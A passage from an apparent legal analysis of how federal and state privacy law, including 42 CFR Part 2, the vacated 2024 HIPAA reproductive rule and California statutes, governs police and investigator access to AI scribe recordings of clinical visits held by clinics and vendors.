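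The definition's wording gives the first reading some support, because the new sentence does not mention an agreement. Still, a clinic has little reason to rely on that reading, since adding two promises to a contract is easy and a clinic that leaves them out may have no right to share the recordings. The promises are clearly necessary if the methadone clinic is not a HIPAA covered entity, for example because it never bills electronically.

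A vendor that made no promise still could not hand over records in response to an ordinary subpoena. Part 2's restrictions bind any "lawful holder", which includes people who receive records under an exception to the consent rules and probably includes a scribe vendor. The promise adds a duty to fight in court if necessary. Without it, the vendor could refuse the prosecutor in writing and leave the clinic to hire a lawyer.

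Part 2 is also stricter than HIPAA about the vendor's suppliers. Under HHS guidance, a QSO may pass records to a contract agent that helps it provide the agreed services, but the agent may send the information only back to the QSO or the program. Some data-exchange organizations asked HHS to withdraw the guidance and expressly include subcontractors in the QSO definition, but HHS refused. A cloud host that only stores files can comply easily, but a language-model provider that keeps transcripts to improve its own products would be much harder to fit within the exception.

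### Why a subpoena is not enough

If a detective calls the methadone clinic, staff cannot confirm that the warehouse worker is a patient without his written consent or a court order, because the clinic is publicly known only for addiction treatment. HIPAA alone would let a clinic give police his name, address and treatment dates in some circumstances. Staff may send the detective a copy of Part 2 and explain that it restricts the disclosure of addiction treatment records in general, but they may not say that it applies to this man's records.

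The vendor has to be equally careful. A support employee who replies "we can't release that because it's from a methadone clinic" has disclosed information that Part 2 protects.

Part 2's restrictions apply even if the person asking is a police officer, has a subpoena or already has the information from another source. No state law may authorize or compel a disclosure that Part 2 forbids.

To get the recording without the patient's consent, police generally need an authorizing court order as well as a subpoena. The order removes Part 2's prohibition but does not compel anyone to disclose. The subpoena compels disclosure but does not remove the prohibition. The combinations work as follows:

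| What police have | What the clinic or vendor does |
|---|---|
| Subpoena only | Must refuse |
| Authorizing order only | The clinic may disclose or refuse; the vendor should refuse unless its BAA permits disclosure |
| Both | Must disclose, unless it has some other legal defense |

When there is an authorizing order but no subpoena, HIPAA gives the vendor less freedom to disclose than the clinic has. HHS noted that such an order alone does not make a disclosure "required by law", and the vendor's other disclosures depend on its business associate agreement (BAA).

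Part 2 contains no general exception for search warrants. A judge who signs one has found probable cause, but has not necessarily made the findings that Part 2 requires or given the record holder a chance to be heard. Police can ask for an authorizing order and a subpoena or other compulsory process in the same application. Officers who arrive with only an ordinary warrant put staff in a difficult position, because refusing entry may be a crime. An organization that had helped programs respond to hundreds of law enforcement requests told HHS that many officers were unfamiliar with Part 2, and that some staff who tried to explain it had been arrested for obstruction.

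### The findings a judge must make

Section 2.65 governs orders to investigate or prosecute a patient. Police, prosecutors or the holder of the records can apply, so a vendor could in principle ask for the order itself. The judge must find all of the following:

1. The crime is extremely serious, such as homicide, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, assault with a deadly weapon, or child abuse or neglect.
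2. The records are reasonably likely to contain information of substantial value to the case.
3. Other ways of getting the information are unavailable or would not work.
4. The public interest and the need for disclosure outweigh the potential harm to the patient, to the doctor-patient relationship and to the program's ability to treat other people.
5. If police or prosecutors applied, the holder of the records had the opportunity to have its own lawyer. A holder that is part of the government must actually have had one.

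If the police wanted to charge the warehouse worker with selling two doses of methadone, they would fail at the first finding because the crime is not serious enough. The list of crimes is not exhaustive, but its examples all involve violence, threats to life or the abuse of children. A recorded confession would be excellent evidence of the sale, but it would not make the crime more serious.

The application must use a fictitious name for the patient unless the court has sealed the case. The judge hears arguments in private and may examine the records, which could include listening to the recorded session. Any order must cover only the essential parts of the record, name or limit the officials who may receive them, and restrict their use to the crime in the application. An order could therefore release a two-minute clip from a year of counseling recordings, but should not release all of them.

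In *People v. Newman* (1973), which predates the present tests, New York prosecutors sought photographs of methadone patients because a murder witness believed she had seen the killer at a clinic. The program's director refused, and New York's highest court ruled for him, relying on a separate federal law that lets the government promise confidentiality to people in drug research. Part 2 still preserves such protections, even against an authorizing order. Without such a promise, prosecutors today could ask for an order under section 2.65, and a murder would satisfy the first finding that section requires.

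### The extra test for what a patient says

Section 2.63 adds a test for "confidential communications" that a patient makes to a program during diagnosis, treatment or referral. An order may authorize their disclosure only in three situations:

- Disclosure is necessary to protect against an existing threat to life or of serious injury.
- Disclosure is necessary to investigate or prosecute an extremely serious crime.
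- The patient has offered evidence about the communications in a legal proceeding.

Nearly everything the warehouse worker says in a counseling session seems to be a confidential communication. The test therefore matters much more for a scribe's recording than for a traditional chart, which combines summaries of what the patient said with attendance dates, doses and test results. A judge could treat the counselor's questions separately, but the questions would often reveal the answers.

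The extra test changes little when police investigate the patient, because section 2.65 already requires an extremely serious crime. It matters most in other cases, such as when prosecutors suspect that the clinic bills Medicaid for counseling sessions that never took place. A judge could authorize disclosure of bills, attendance records and the scribe's logs, but should not authorize disclosure of what patients said, because billing fraud is not normally an extremely serious crime under Part 2. At an ordinary clinic, prosecutors could obtain a month of recordings with a section 3486 subpoena.

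Part 2 lets people who audit or evaluate a program for Medicare or Medicaid see identifying information without the patient's consent or a court order, if they agree in writing to protect it and limit its use. This includes civil investigations of the program by agencies that oversee Medicare or Medicaid. Section 2.63 restricts only court orders, so an auditor might be able to hear a session that a judge could not release to a prosecutor. But the auditor could not use the patient's words to prosecute him.

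The rules are less clear if police want the recording to prosecute the coworker for the stabbing. Section 2.63 would not stop them, since assault with a deadly weapon is on its list and the patient need not be the person who committed the crime. But section 2.65 covers investigations of patients, section 2.66 covers investigations of programs and record holders, and section 2.64 covers noncriminal matters, so none clearly fits a criminal case against the coworker. Prosecutors could rely on the statute behind Part 2, which lets a court authorize disclosure for good cause, and leave the judge to decide which procedure to follow.

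### Who hears about the application

When police apply for an order to investigate a patient, they must normally notify "the person holding the records" and give that person a chance to present evidence. They need not notify the patient. If police go to the vendor, the vendor may be the only one that hears about the application. A clinic that can download the same recording could argue that it also holds the records, but it would first have to learn of the application.

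The vendor can explain what the file contains and whether police could get the information elsewhere, but it knows much less about other findings, such as whether disclosure would damage the patient's treatment or make other patients leave the clinic. A counselor or the clinic's medical director could give that evidence, so a vendor that is serious about its promise to resist needs to involve the clinic, unless a court order forbids it.

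The three types of order differ in both notice and purpose:

| Purpose | Notice before the order | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate or prosecute a patient (2.65) | The holder of the records | The five findings above |
| Investigate the program or the holder (2.66) | None, if the judge agrees | Other sources are unavailable, ineffective or incomplete; the public interest outweighs the harm |
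| Civil, administrative or legislative proceeding (2.64) | The patient and the holder | Other sources are unavailable or ineffective; the public interest outweighs the harm |

A judge can approve an order against the program or holder without prior notice because a suspect might destroy evidence. Once investigators carry out the order, the program, the holder and affected patients must have a chance to ask the judge to cancel or change it. If contacting patients individually is impractical, a notice in local newspapers or on television may be enough. Section 2.65's own notice requirement also does not apply when investigators seek both types of order together.

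The phrase "the person holding the records" also means a vendor can be the target of an investigation. If investigators suspected a scribe company of inventing parts of clinical notes to increase its customers' billing, they could seek a methadone clinic's recordings under section 2.66 without first telling the company or the clinic.

### Limits on using the recording against the patient

Part 2 continues to protect the patient after police have the recording. Without his consent or an authorizing court order, no one may use it in a criminal, civil, administrative or legislative proceeding against him. This applies to anyone who obtains the record, including someone who got it by mistake. eCFR lists four uses that the rule forbids:

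- introducing the record, or testimony about it, as evidence in court
- relying on it in a decision by a government agency
- using it for a law enforcement purpose or investigation
- using it in an application for a warrant

The last two are important because investigators can use a recording without showing it to a jury. If the vendor mistakenly emails the session to a detective, the detective is not allowed to use the confession to get a warrant for the warehouse worker's apartment, even if officers would find methadone there. HIPAA alone would not prevent the detective from doing so.

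The ban on use in administrative proceedings should also prevent immigration authorities from using what the patient said to deport him. They could seek an order under section 2.64, which requires notice to the patient. But most deportation cases don't involve an extremely serious crime or a threat to life, so section 2.63 should keep his statements out of the case.

These limits protect the patient but do much less for other people he mentions. Police who lawfully obtain the recording to investigate the coworker could probably use it against the coworker. Investigators may also find it hard to forget what they heard. A county government told HHS during the rulemaking that destroying the records does not undo what investigators have learned.

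A program also may not knowingly enroll or employ an undercover agent or informant without a special court order, and no one may use what that person learns to prosecute a patient.

### Investigators who did not know they had protected records

The 2024 rule includes a safe harbor that limits the civil and criminal liability of some investigators who receive Part 2 records without the necessary court order. It applies only when they are investigating a program or a record holder. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) stresses that it does not cover investigations of patients, so police pursuing the warehouse worker could not use it.

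Investigators must first make reasonable efforts to find out whether Part 2 applies. If they have reason to believe that a provider offers addiction services, they must do all of the following no more than 60 days before demanding records:

- search the federal government's online directory of treatment facilities
- search a similar state database, if there is one
- check the provider's website, if available, or its physical location
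- read the provider's privacy notice, if they can find it online or on the premises

HHS originally proposed weaker checks. Investigators could have searched a state's prescription database, but commenters pointed out that many addiction programs do not report to those databases. Some commenters wanted investigators to ask the provider directly, but HHS objected that this could alert a suspect to the investigation.

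The checks work reasonably well when investigators go to a clinic, but badly when they send the demand to a scribe vendor, because a software company will not appear in a directory of treatment facilities and its website may not mention that it serves methadone clinics. An agency that subpoenas all of a vendor's recordings from one state could check the vendor, find no link to addiction treatment, and still receive recordings of thousands of counseling sessions.

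Investigators should not be able to rely on a search for the vendor's name, because the safe harbor requires them to determine whether Part 2 applies to the records as well as to the person holding them. They would need to identify the clinics whose recordings they want and check each one. But HHS has not written a separate procedure for vendors, so a judge may have to decide whether such a search was enough.

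An investigator who discovers Part 2 records has to secure them and immediately stop using and disclosing them. The agency then has up to 120 days to choose among three options:

1. Apply for an authorizing order under section 2.66.
2. Return the records to the program or holder, if the law allows it.
3. Destroy them so that nobody can recover the patient's identity.

The agency must act within a reasonable time, and 120 days is the maximum. If a judge rejects its application and no appeal remains, the agency must return or destroy the records immediately. To get an order after the fact, the agency must also show that it met the conditions of the safe harbor. It cannot support its application with information from records it obtained in violation of Part 2.

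Critics told HHS that the safe harbor would encourage agencies to demand records first and seek permission later. HHS answered that fraud investigators often look at payments and do not know that a provider treats addiction. That is plausible for a general practice with a small addiction unit, but less so for a methadone clinic. A vendor can also prevent this confusion by telling investigators which of its customers are Part 2 programs, without identifying any patient.

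### How consent weakens the protection

Patients of a Part 2 program can now sign one consent to share their records for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital or other covered entity that receives records under this consent can share them again as HIPAA permits, but not for proceedings against the patient. The change makes care safer in some ways, since a surgeon who knows a patient takes methadone can avoid a dangerous combination of drugs. It also makes the records easier for investigators to obtain.

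Suppose the warehouse worker signs the consent, the clinic sends a detailed counseling note to a local hospital, and a grand jury investigating the coworker then subpoenas the hospital. Because the case is not against the patient, the hospital can probably answer as it would for any other record, without an authorizing order. The clinic would have to refuse a subpoena for the same note unless there was an order.

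The scribe vendor's position may depend on how it received the recording. If it received the audio as a qualified service organization (QSO), it should insist on an authorizing order. If the clinic instead sent the audio under the patient's single consent, the vendor is a business associate that received records for health care operations, and it could argue that the looser HIPAA rules apply. Many clinics will have both a QSO agreement and a signed consent. HHS has not explained which controls, so the clinic's contract should make clear that the vendor receives recordings as a QSO.

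Hospitals, insurers and business associates that receive records under the single consent do not have to keep them apart from other files. Some commenters asked HHS to declare that the information was no longer a Part 2 record. HHS refused, because recipients still have to obey the ban on using it against the patient. A hospital must therefore keep protecting the information but need not label it, so a records clerk who answers a subpoena two years later may see a paragraph about methadone with no sign of where it came from.

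Each disclosure made with the patient's consent must include a written warning about Part 2 and either a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of it. But the warning can be lost when staff copy a paragraph into another note or a scribe summarizes it. Police who receive that record may use it against the patient without realizing that Part 2 forbids this. The patient's lawyer could then object, but only by tracing the paragraph back to the methadone clinic. Hospitals can voluntarily use software tags to mark sensitive data, and HHS pointed to an existing technical standard for doing so.

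A patient may also consent to the use of his records in a case against him. Commenters warned that police or prosecutors could pressure patients into signing, perhaps as part of a plea bargain. HHS responded by forbidding programs to combine this consent with any other. A separate form makes it harder to hide the permission in admission paperwork, but does little to protect a defendant from pressure if the alternative is jail. When a court makes treatment a condition of release, the patient can also consent to the program reporting to probation officers or prosecutors, and may be unable to withdraw that consent until the case or period of supervision ends.

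### The cost of stricter rules

Part 2 can also prevent disclosures that many people would want. HIPAA allows a clinic to warn someone about a serious and imminent threat, but Part 2 has no general equivalent. If the patient threatened to kill the coworker, the counselor might have to get an emergency court order before telling police, or warn them without revealing that the patient was in addiction treatment.

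An exception lets staff report to police a patient's crimes or threats against the program's staff and crimes on its premises. They may give the circumstances and the patient's name, address, and last known location. The exception refers to the program's personnel, so a vendor employee who heard the incident on a recording could not rely on it. Staff may also report suspected child abuse as state law requires, but the original recording remains protected in any case that follows. Commenters asked HHS to add abuse of elderly and vulnerable adults, and HHS replied that Congress would have to do that.

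One commenter argued that separate rules add to the stigma of addiction without benefiting patients. The argument is strongest for routine treatment, where missing information can hurt someone. It is much weaker for police demands, because people addicted to illegal drugs, unlike most diabetics, often have to admit to a crime to explain their illness.

### Counseling notes

The 2024 rule created a category called substance use disorder counseling notes, defined almost the same way as HIPAA's psychotherapy notes. The category covers notes that an addiction or mental health professional writes about a private, group, joint or family counseling session and keeps separately.

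Whether a scribe's transcript qualifies as substance use disorder counseling notes is as uncertain here as the equivalent question in ordinary therapy. HHS described these notes as primarily for the treating clinician's own use, so the case is stronger for a transcript that only the counselor can open.

The main benefit is that the single consent does not cover counseling notes. The clinic needs a separate consent to send them to a hospital or insurer, and cannot refuse treatment if the patient declines to sign. A properly separated transcript is therefore less likely to end up in an unlabeled hospital chart. The progress note the scribe drafts from it would not have this protection, because summaries do not count as counseling notes.

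Sharing such a transcript with the vendor is also easier than sharing psychotherapy notes under HIPAA. Part 2's restrictions do not apply when a program gives a QSO information that the QSO needs to provide its services, and those services should include storing counseling notes.

The counseling-notes label gives limited protection against a court order. The notes can still be disclosed without consent in the situations section 2.63 describes, such as an extremely serious crime, and under an order for a noncriminal proceeding. Agencies may also see the notes when auditing the counselor who wrote them. The exceptions do not include orders to investigate the program, so a clinic has an additional argument against handing over its transcripts if fraud investigators demand them.

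### Penalties and enforcement

Before the 2024 rule, violations of Part 2 carried only criminal penalties, and commenters told HHS that enforcement had been limited. The penalties are now the same as HIPAA's. HHS can impose civil fines, the Justice Department can prosecute, and patients can complain directly to HHS about a program, a QSO or any other lawful holder. In August 2025 the health secretary assigned civil enforcement to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which also enforces HIPAA.

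A vendor that wrongly gave police a counseling session could therefore face a federal investigation. The size of any fine would depend on how careless the vendor had been, and HHS generally cannot fine an organization that corrects a violation within 30 days unless the cause was willful neglect. A vendor probably could not fully correct a disclosure after detectives had listened to the recording.

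The clinic would normally have to notify the patient of such a breach. Part 2 does not place the same duty on a QSO, because the 2020 statute mentioned only programs. The clinic therefore depends on HIPAA or its contract to make the vendor report the breach. Part 2 also gives patients a right to a list of certain disclosures, but HHS has postponed the compliance date until it revises the matching HIPAA right.

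Federal, state and local investigators must report to HHS within 60 days of the end of each year. They must say how many times they applied for orders after receiving Part 2 records by accident, how many of those applications judges denied because of violations, and how many times they returned or destroyed records. The reports for 2026, due by March 1, 2027, should give the first indication of how often investigators use the safe harbor since compliance became mandatory. However, Part 2 does not require HHS to publish the reports or investigators to say whether the records came from a clinic or a vendor.

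## The vacated federal rule on reproductive records and the state laws that remain

Part 2 protects records because an addiction treatment program created them. In April 2024 HHS issued a rule that instead protected reproductive care records by forbidding disclosure for certain purposes. A federal court in Texas vacated nearly all of that rule about 14 months later. Patients now depend mainly on state laws, and it is often unclear whether those laws bind a scribe vendor.

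Suppose a woman from a state that bans abortion travels to Los Angeles and has one legally. A scribe records the consultation, in which she says her sister booked and paid for the flight. Investigators in her home state want the recording to find out who helped her.

### What the 2024 rule prohibited

HHS wrote the rule in response to *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion. According to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule To Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024), patients who feared an investigation would avoid lawful care or withhold information from their doctors. Before the 2024 rule, the Privacy Rule applied the same standards to nearly all PHI, and psychotherapy notes were the main exception.

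The rule barred clinics and their business associates from disclosing PHI to investigate or penalize anyone for the "mere act" of seeking, obtaining, providing or facilitating lawful reproductive care, or to identify anyone for that purpose. The ban depended on why someone wanted the information, so the Los Angeles clinic would have had to refuse the home-state investigators. But it could have used the same recording to defend itself against a negligence claim or given it to an inspector general for an audit.

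The ban covered only care that was lawful where the patient received it or that federal law protected. The recipient of a request had to presume that care provided by someone else was lawful, unless it actually knew otherwise or the requester supplied facts showing a substantial basis for doubt. Scribe vendors don't provide care, so they would have started with this presumption for every request.

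Anyone who wanted PHI "potentially related" to reproductive care for health oversight, a legal proceeding, law enforcement or a coroner's work also had to sign an attestation. eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an attestation is required* lists what the document had to contain:

- a specific description of the information, with the patients' names if practicable
- who would disclose it and who would receive it
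- a clear statement that the purpose was not a prohibited one
- a warning about criminal penalties for knowingly obtaining PHI in violation of HIPAA
- the requester's signature and the date

An attestation was invalid if it lacked a required element, included an extra one, or if a reasonable recipient would not believe it. A clinic or vendor that later found a materially false statement in the attestation had to stop disclosing the records.

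The rule named business associates throughout, so the ban clearly covered vendors. A subpoena did not lift the ban. HHS explained that a disclosure to police who suspected someone of obtaining reproductive care was allowed only if the law required it and the ban did not apply. Investigators in the Los Angeles example could not have truthfully signed the attestation, so the vendor would have had to refuse their request.

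### Purl v. HHS

Carmen Purl, a doctor who owns a walk-in clinic in Texas, sued over the rule in 2024, arguing that it interfered with her duty to report abuse and cooperate with investigators. Her clinic treats many children and pregnant women, and the state's child protection agency asks it for the complete records of suspected abuse victims ten to twelve times a year. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk granted her a preliminary injunction on December 22, 2024, the day before clinics had to comply. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Purl's HIPAA Ruling Rolls Back Essential Reproductive Privacy Protections Nationwide*, Republican attorneys general brought three other suits, one of them on behalf of 14 states.

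After the administration changed, HHS told the court that its new leaders were reviewing the rule and that it would not address the merits further. Kacsmaryk treated HHS's arguments on the merits as abandoned but still considered the ones it had filed on January 17, 2025, three days before the change. He ruled for Purl on June 18 in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025).

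Kacsmaryk first found that the rule obstructed abuse investigations. Congress wrote in HIPAA that nothing in the statute may be construed to "invalidate or limit" laws on child-abuse reporting or public health investigations. HHS replied that the rule left doctors free to report abuse, and that "limit" should mean overriding a state law. Under a broader reading, it warned, even requiring a doctor to have a valid basis for a report would be unlawful. Kacsmaryk read "limit" to include any restriction and identified four in the rule: the ban on some reports, the need to screen records for reproductive information, the need to judge whether care was lawful, and the attestation.

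HHS had the better argument about the attestation, at least for abuse reports, which fall under paragraph (b) of section 164.512. The attestation requirement did not mention that paragraph. Kacsmaryk had a stronger argument about the ban, because HHS had written that a clinic could not report abuse solely because a parent sought reproductive care for a child. That overrode any state's decision to treat such care as abuse. The Texas attorney general had already said that some gender-related surgery on children could be abuse.

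The second objection was the burden on clinics. Purl estimated that training would cost $100 to $300 per employee and that closing for an hour to hold it would cost $1,385. HHS called her figures unsupported and pointed out that the presumption of lawfulness spared staff from researching other states' laws. Kacsmaryk answered that the presumption moved the burden to state investigators. HHS had conceded that attestations would delay some law enforcement investigations.

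Training would cost a clinic with about 18 employees a few thousand dollars, which seems modest. Screening was harder. The rule defined reproductive care to include all matters relating to the reproductive system. Purl's staff typically ask female patients about their last period and past pregnancies, so the file of a woman with a sore throat could be "potentially related". A scribe vendor that received a request for a month of visits would have had to search every transcript.

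Kacsmaryk's third ground was that HHS lacked the authority to issue the rule. Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great political significance. HHS argued that Congress had told it to set standards for using and disclosing health information, and that its rule on psychotherapy notes already singled out one sensitive type. Kacsmaryk accepted that this reading of the statute was plausible, but he thought abortion and gender care required clear authorization, which the statute did not give. He also held that HHS could not define "public health" to exclude investigations of people for seeking care, or use its definition of "person" to stop doctors from reporting harm to a fetus as child abuse. He listed 21 states that define substance abuse during pregnancy as child abuse or neglect.

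The doctrine makes it a close question whether HHS had the authority to issue the rule. A rule that protected every patient's records from investigations of lawful care would have been easier to defend, because HHS would not have been choosing which care deserved protection. The department stopped defending the rule before Kacsmaryk ruled, and no appeals court has reviewed his reasoning. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal on September 10, 2025, according to Tanabe, a lawyer at Haynes and Boone.

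### What survived, and what HHS has done since

Kacsmaryk vacated the rule nationwide because the Fifth Circuit treats that as the default remedy for unlawful agency action. HHS had asked him to limit relief to Purl and her clinic. The *Amended Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), issued on July 3, keeps only the rule's changes to the privacy notices that clinics give patients, except for three paragraphs. The surviving changes concern addiction treatment records, and clinics had until February 16, 2026, to make them. In *Final Update on the 2024 HIPAA Final Rule Regarding Reproductive Health*, Leloudis (2025) advised clinics to remove any reproductive provisions they had already added to their notices.

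The outdated eCFR text still included the attestation requirement in June 2026. After the ruling, HHS said it would "determine next steps" once it had reviewed the decision. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes a different Privacy Rule update, which HHS issued in November 2026. The update cuts the time clinics have to give patients their records from 30 days to 15 and makes transfers to personal health apps free. It takes effect in January 2027, and clinics have until July to comply. HIPAA generally does not bind the companies behind these apps, so a patient who moves a sensitive note into one may make the note easier for investigators to obtain.

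### California's restrictions on disclosure

California's medical privacy act normally requires a clinic to release information when a law specifically compels it, but the state has made an exception for abortion records. Under *Civil Code section 56.108* (Public.Law), a provider may not release them in response to a subpoena or request based on another state's law that interferes with California's abortion rights, or on an out-of-state civil action whose sole purpose is to punish.

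A broader provision in the same section of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars providers from cooperating with another state's inquiry, or giving it medical information, if this would identify someone in connection with a lawful abortion. They must also refuse federal law enforcement agencies "to the extent permitted by federal law". Another section of the code lists exceptions, and the ban does not block investigations of California crimes. A 2025 law, SB 497, sets similar limits for gender-affirming care, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 497 Medical Information About Legally Protected Healthcare Activity*.

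California has also made these demands harder to serve. A subpoena from another state ordinarily has no force against a California clinic until someone reissues it under California procedure. California forbids search warrants and subpoenas in investigations of abortions that are lawful there, and requires an affidavit with any out-of-state legal process (Williams Institute, 2024). The Los Angeles clinic therefore has to refuse the home-state investigators, much as it would have under the 2024 federal rule.

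Louisiana sought the extradition of a California doctor whom it accused of providing abortion drugs by telehealth, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

A third California law, Senate Bill 81, has been in force since September 2025. It adds immigration status and place of birth to the medical information that the state's privacy act protects, and restricts disclosure of that information for immigration enforcement. Health facilities must also, as far as possible, keep immigration officers out of nonpublic areas unless the officers have a judicial warrant or court order, but this rule does not cover a vendor's servers. If the warehouse worker's doctor practiced in California, the law would protect his recorded remark about having no papers. It would also protect his birthplace, which HIPAA lets a clinic give to police who are looking for a suspect.

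### Whether these laws bind the vendor

Section 56.108 names providers, health plans, contractors and employers. A scribe company probably does not qualify as a contractor, because the privacy act uses that word for medical groups, pharmacy benefit managers and similar organizations.

Two other parts of the act may cover the vendor. The first treats a business organized to maintain medical information for providers or patients as if it were a provider. This description fits a vendor that keeps recordings for clinicians to replay better than one that deletes them after drafting the note. The second lets clinics share information with companies that process medical data for them, and forbids those companies from disclosing it further in ways that would violate the act. Drafting notes from recordings is medical data processing, so the second part is the stronger basis for covering the vendor.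 If the clinic could not lawfully release the Los Angeles recording, its vendor probably could not either.

AB 352, a California law passed in 2023, applies more directly. It covers businesses that electronically store information about sensitive services on a provider's behalf, as most scribe vendors do. These businesses had until July 2024 to develop the ability to limit who can see information on abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care, and to prevent its transfer out of state. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 56.101* also lists the ability to separate that information from the rest of the patient's record and to automatically disable access to it from other states.

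| California law | Main effect on a recorded visit | Does it reach a scribe vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 56.108 | Bars release to other states investigating lawful abortions | Probably, through the rule on data processors |
| SB 497 | Sets similar limits for gender-affirming care | Probably, for the same reason |
| AB 352's storage duties | Require separation and out-of-state access controls | Yes, if it stores recordings that cover these subjects |
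| SB 81 | Restricts disclosure for immigration enforcement | Disclosure limits probably; rules on building access no |

### How to separate speech by subject

AB 352 is easier to apply to a chart than to a transcript of a visit. An abortion appears in the chart as a procedure code, a diagnosis code and perhaps a prescription for the drug mifepristone, and software can hide the entries that contain them. A transcript has no codes, and the statute does not specify how to separate the protected parts from the rest.

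A vendor could label a whole recording by the type of visit. This would identify the Los Angeles consultation, but not a back pain visit two years later in which the patient mentions the abortion.

Software could instead mark the relevant passages in each transcript. A language model would probably find most plain references to an abortion, but it could easily miss "my sister paid for the flight to Los Angeles", which contains no medical term and is exactly what the investigators want. It could also flag too much, since doctors call a miscarriage a "spontaneous abortion" and prescribe misoprostol, which is used in abortions, for stomach ulcers. The vendor would have to cut the matching audio as well. Marking the passages would also create a list of patients who had discussed abortion, which an investigator could demand.

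The most reliable method is to treat every recording as sensitive and block all out-of-state access to it. This does little harm to patient care, because another doctor normally needs the signed note and not the audio. Blocking all out-of-state access to the notes would be dangerous, because an emergency doctor in another state who is treating a bleeding patient may need to know about an abortion the week before.

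The scribe can also undo the separation. If the model copies the patient's remark into the draft of her back-pain note and the doctor signs it, the remark is in an ordinary paragraph that software might not hide. The doctor has to notice it and decide whether the note needs it.

### Maryland and Connecticut

Hooper Lundy's *Federal Court Vacates HIPAA Reproductive Health Privacy Rule Nationally* describes a Maryland statute that bars health information exchanges and electronic health networks from disclosing mifepristone data, or codes for abortion and other sensitive care, without the patient's written consent. A scribe vendor that only drafts notes for its own customers is probably neither an exchange nor a network. Even if the statute did cover the vendor, a recording of a patient describing her abortion contains no codes for it to protect.

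Connecticut's 2022 law suits speech better because it protects communications between patient and provider about reproductive care that is legal in the state. A HIPAA covered entity may not disclose them in civil, probate, legislative or administrative proceedings without the patient's written consent. But the law doesn't name business associates or cover criminal proceedings, so a prosecutor's subpoena to a vendor would fall outside it for either reason.

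### Federal demands and vendors in other states

HIPAA lets stricter state privacy laws stand, and Kacsmaryk acknowledged in *Purl* that states may still pass their own protections for these records. But HIPAA's exception for stricter state laws does not help a clinic when federal investigators rely on another statute, because a valid federal demand overrides a conflicting state law under the Constitution.

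The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, applied this rule to health data in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. DEA* (2017). Oregon required a court order before anyone could search its prescription database for an investigation, but Congress had authorized the Drug Enforcement Administration to issue its own subpoenas. The court held that the federal statute prevailed. A section 3486 subpoena or a federal grand jury subpoena for a California recording would probably prevail over state law in the same way, though the clinic could still argue that the demand was improper or too broad, as hospitals did in the gender-care cases.

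California's law still matters when federal agents have no compulsory process. HIPAA allows a clinic to answer some informal requests, but section 56.108 requires the clinic to refuse if the answer would identify an abortion patient.

State demands for records can put a vendor under conflicting laws when it is based outside the state where the patient received care. If the company that recorded the Los Angeles consultation has its headquarters in the patient's home state, investigators there can go to a local judge, who has power over the company and may see no reason to apply California law. The Kansas attorney general's opinion takes that position about providers who cite another state's stricter privacy rules. The vendor could then face contempt at home if it refuses and liability in California if it complies.

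Keeping the recording on a California server may not protect it from an order to the vendor, since the vendor would still control the file. AB 352's access controls work best against routine sharing, such as a hospital in another state opening the patient's record. They help less against an order to the vendor, unless the vendor has no way to retrieve the recording.

The patient's best chance may be that someone in California learns of the demand in time to intervene. One bill analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would require any person or entity that receives a subpoena about lawful abortion or gender-affirming care to tell the state's attorney general within seven days. The proposed wording is broad enough to include a scribe vendor, although a federal nondisclosure order would probably override the requirement.

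## Lawsuits over recorded visits in Washington and California

State privacy laws limit what a clinic or vendor may hand over, but patients have also sued clinics over the recordings themselves. These suits affect which recordings exist, who can obtain them and whether a court may use them as evidence, so they matter for government access even though no government agency was demanding records in these cases.

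### A patient's request for her own recording

In March 2026 The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State used DAX to record a telehealth visit between Gail Renee Raphael and her primary care doctor, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. The doctor, who had been unable to find a rheumatologist to treat Raphael, withdrew from her care at the end of the visit. Raphael asked Clark County Superior Court to give her access to the recording.

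Washington's health information act lets patients examine or copy their recorded health information within 15 working days of a written request. A provider may refuse if it reasonably concludes that the information is solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. The clinic argued that it used the recording only for administrative purposes.

In a joint brief supporting the clinic, the AMA and Washington's medical and hospital associations argued that only the doctor's final note reflects professional judgment and serves the patient's care, while a recording or transcript is a temporary aid, like dictation. On August 7, 2026, the court ruled for the clinic. It defined an administrative purpose as one "for the internal operation or use of an institution" and found that helping doctors write up a visit fits that definition.

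The decision comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. The exemption applies only if the clinic uses its recordings for a "solely" administrative purpose. A doctor who replays a recording to check a patient's drug allergies is using it for treatment, so a patient of that clinic would have a stronger case than Raphael did.

### Whether audio belongs in the designated record set

HIPAA gives patients a separate right to see and copy their designated record set. Under 45 CFR 164.501, the set includes a provider's medical and billing records about a patient, and any other records the provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about patients. It covers records that another company maintains for the provider, so storing audio with a vendor does not exclude it.

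HIPAA's access right has no exception for administrative purposes. Its main exclusions are psychotherapy notes and information compiled for a legal proceeding. A state law that gives patients less access does not reduce the federal right, so a patient who loses under Washington's act can still argue that HIPAA entitles her to the audio. She would have to complain to HHS, because patients cannot sue under HIPAA.

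A patient could argue that the audio is the most complete medical record of the visit, since the software drafts the note from it and other doctors later rely on the signed note. A clinic could respond that its doctors make decisions from the visit and the note, and that most of them never replay the audio. The outcome probably depends on how the clinic uses the recordings. If doctors can open them and sometimes use them to settle what a patient said, the recordings are hard to exclude from the medical record. If the vendor deletes the audio after drafting the note and nobody at the clinic can play it, the clinic has a good case for excluding it. A written policy that excludes audio will not help much if doctors use the recordings anyway.

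Counting a recording as part of the medical record does not always benefit patients. States generally require providers to keep medical records for years, so a clinic may have to keep such a recording just as long, and investigators could demand it at any point in that period. The Washington court's reasoning therefore makes it easier for a clinic to justify deleting recordings early.

### Closed to the patient but open to a subpoena

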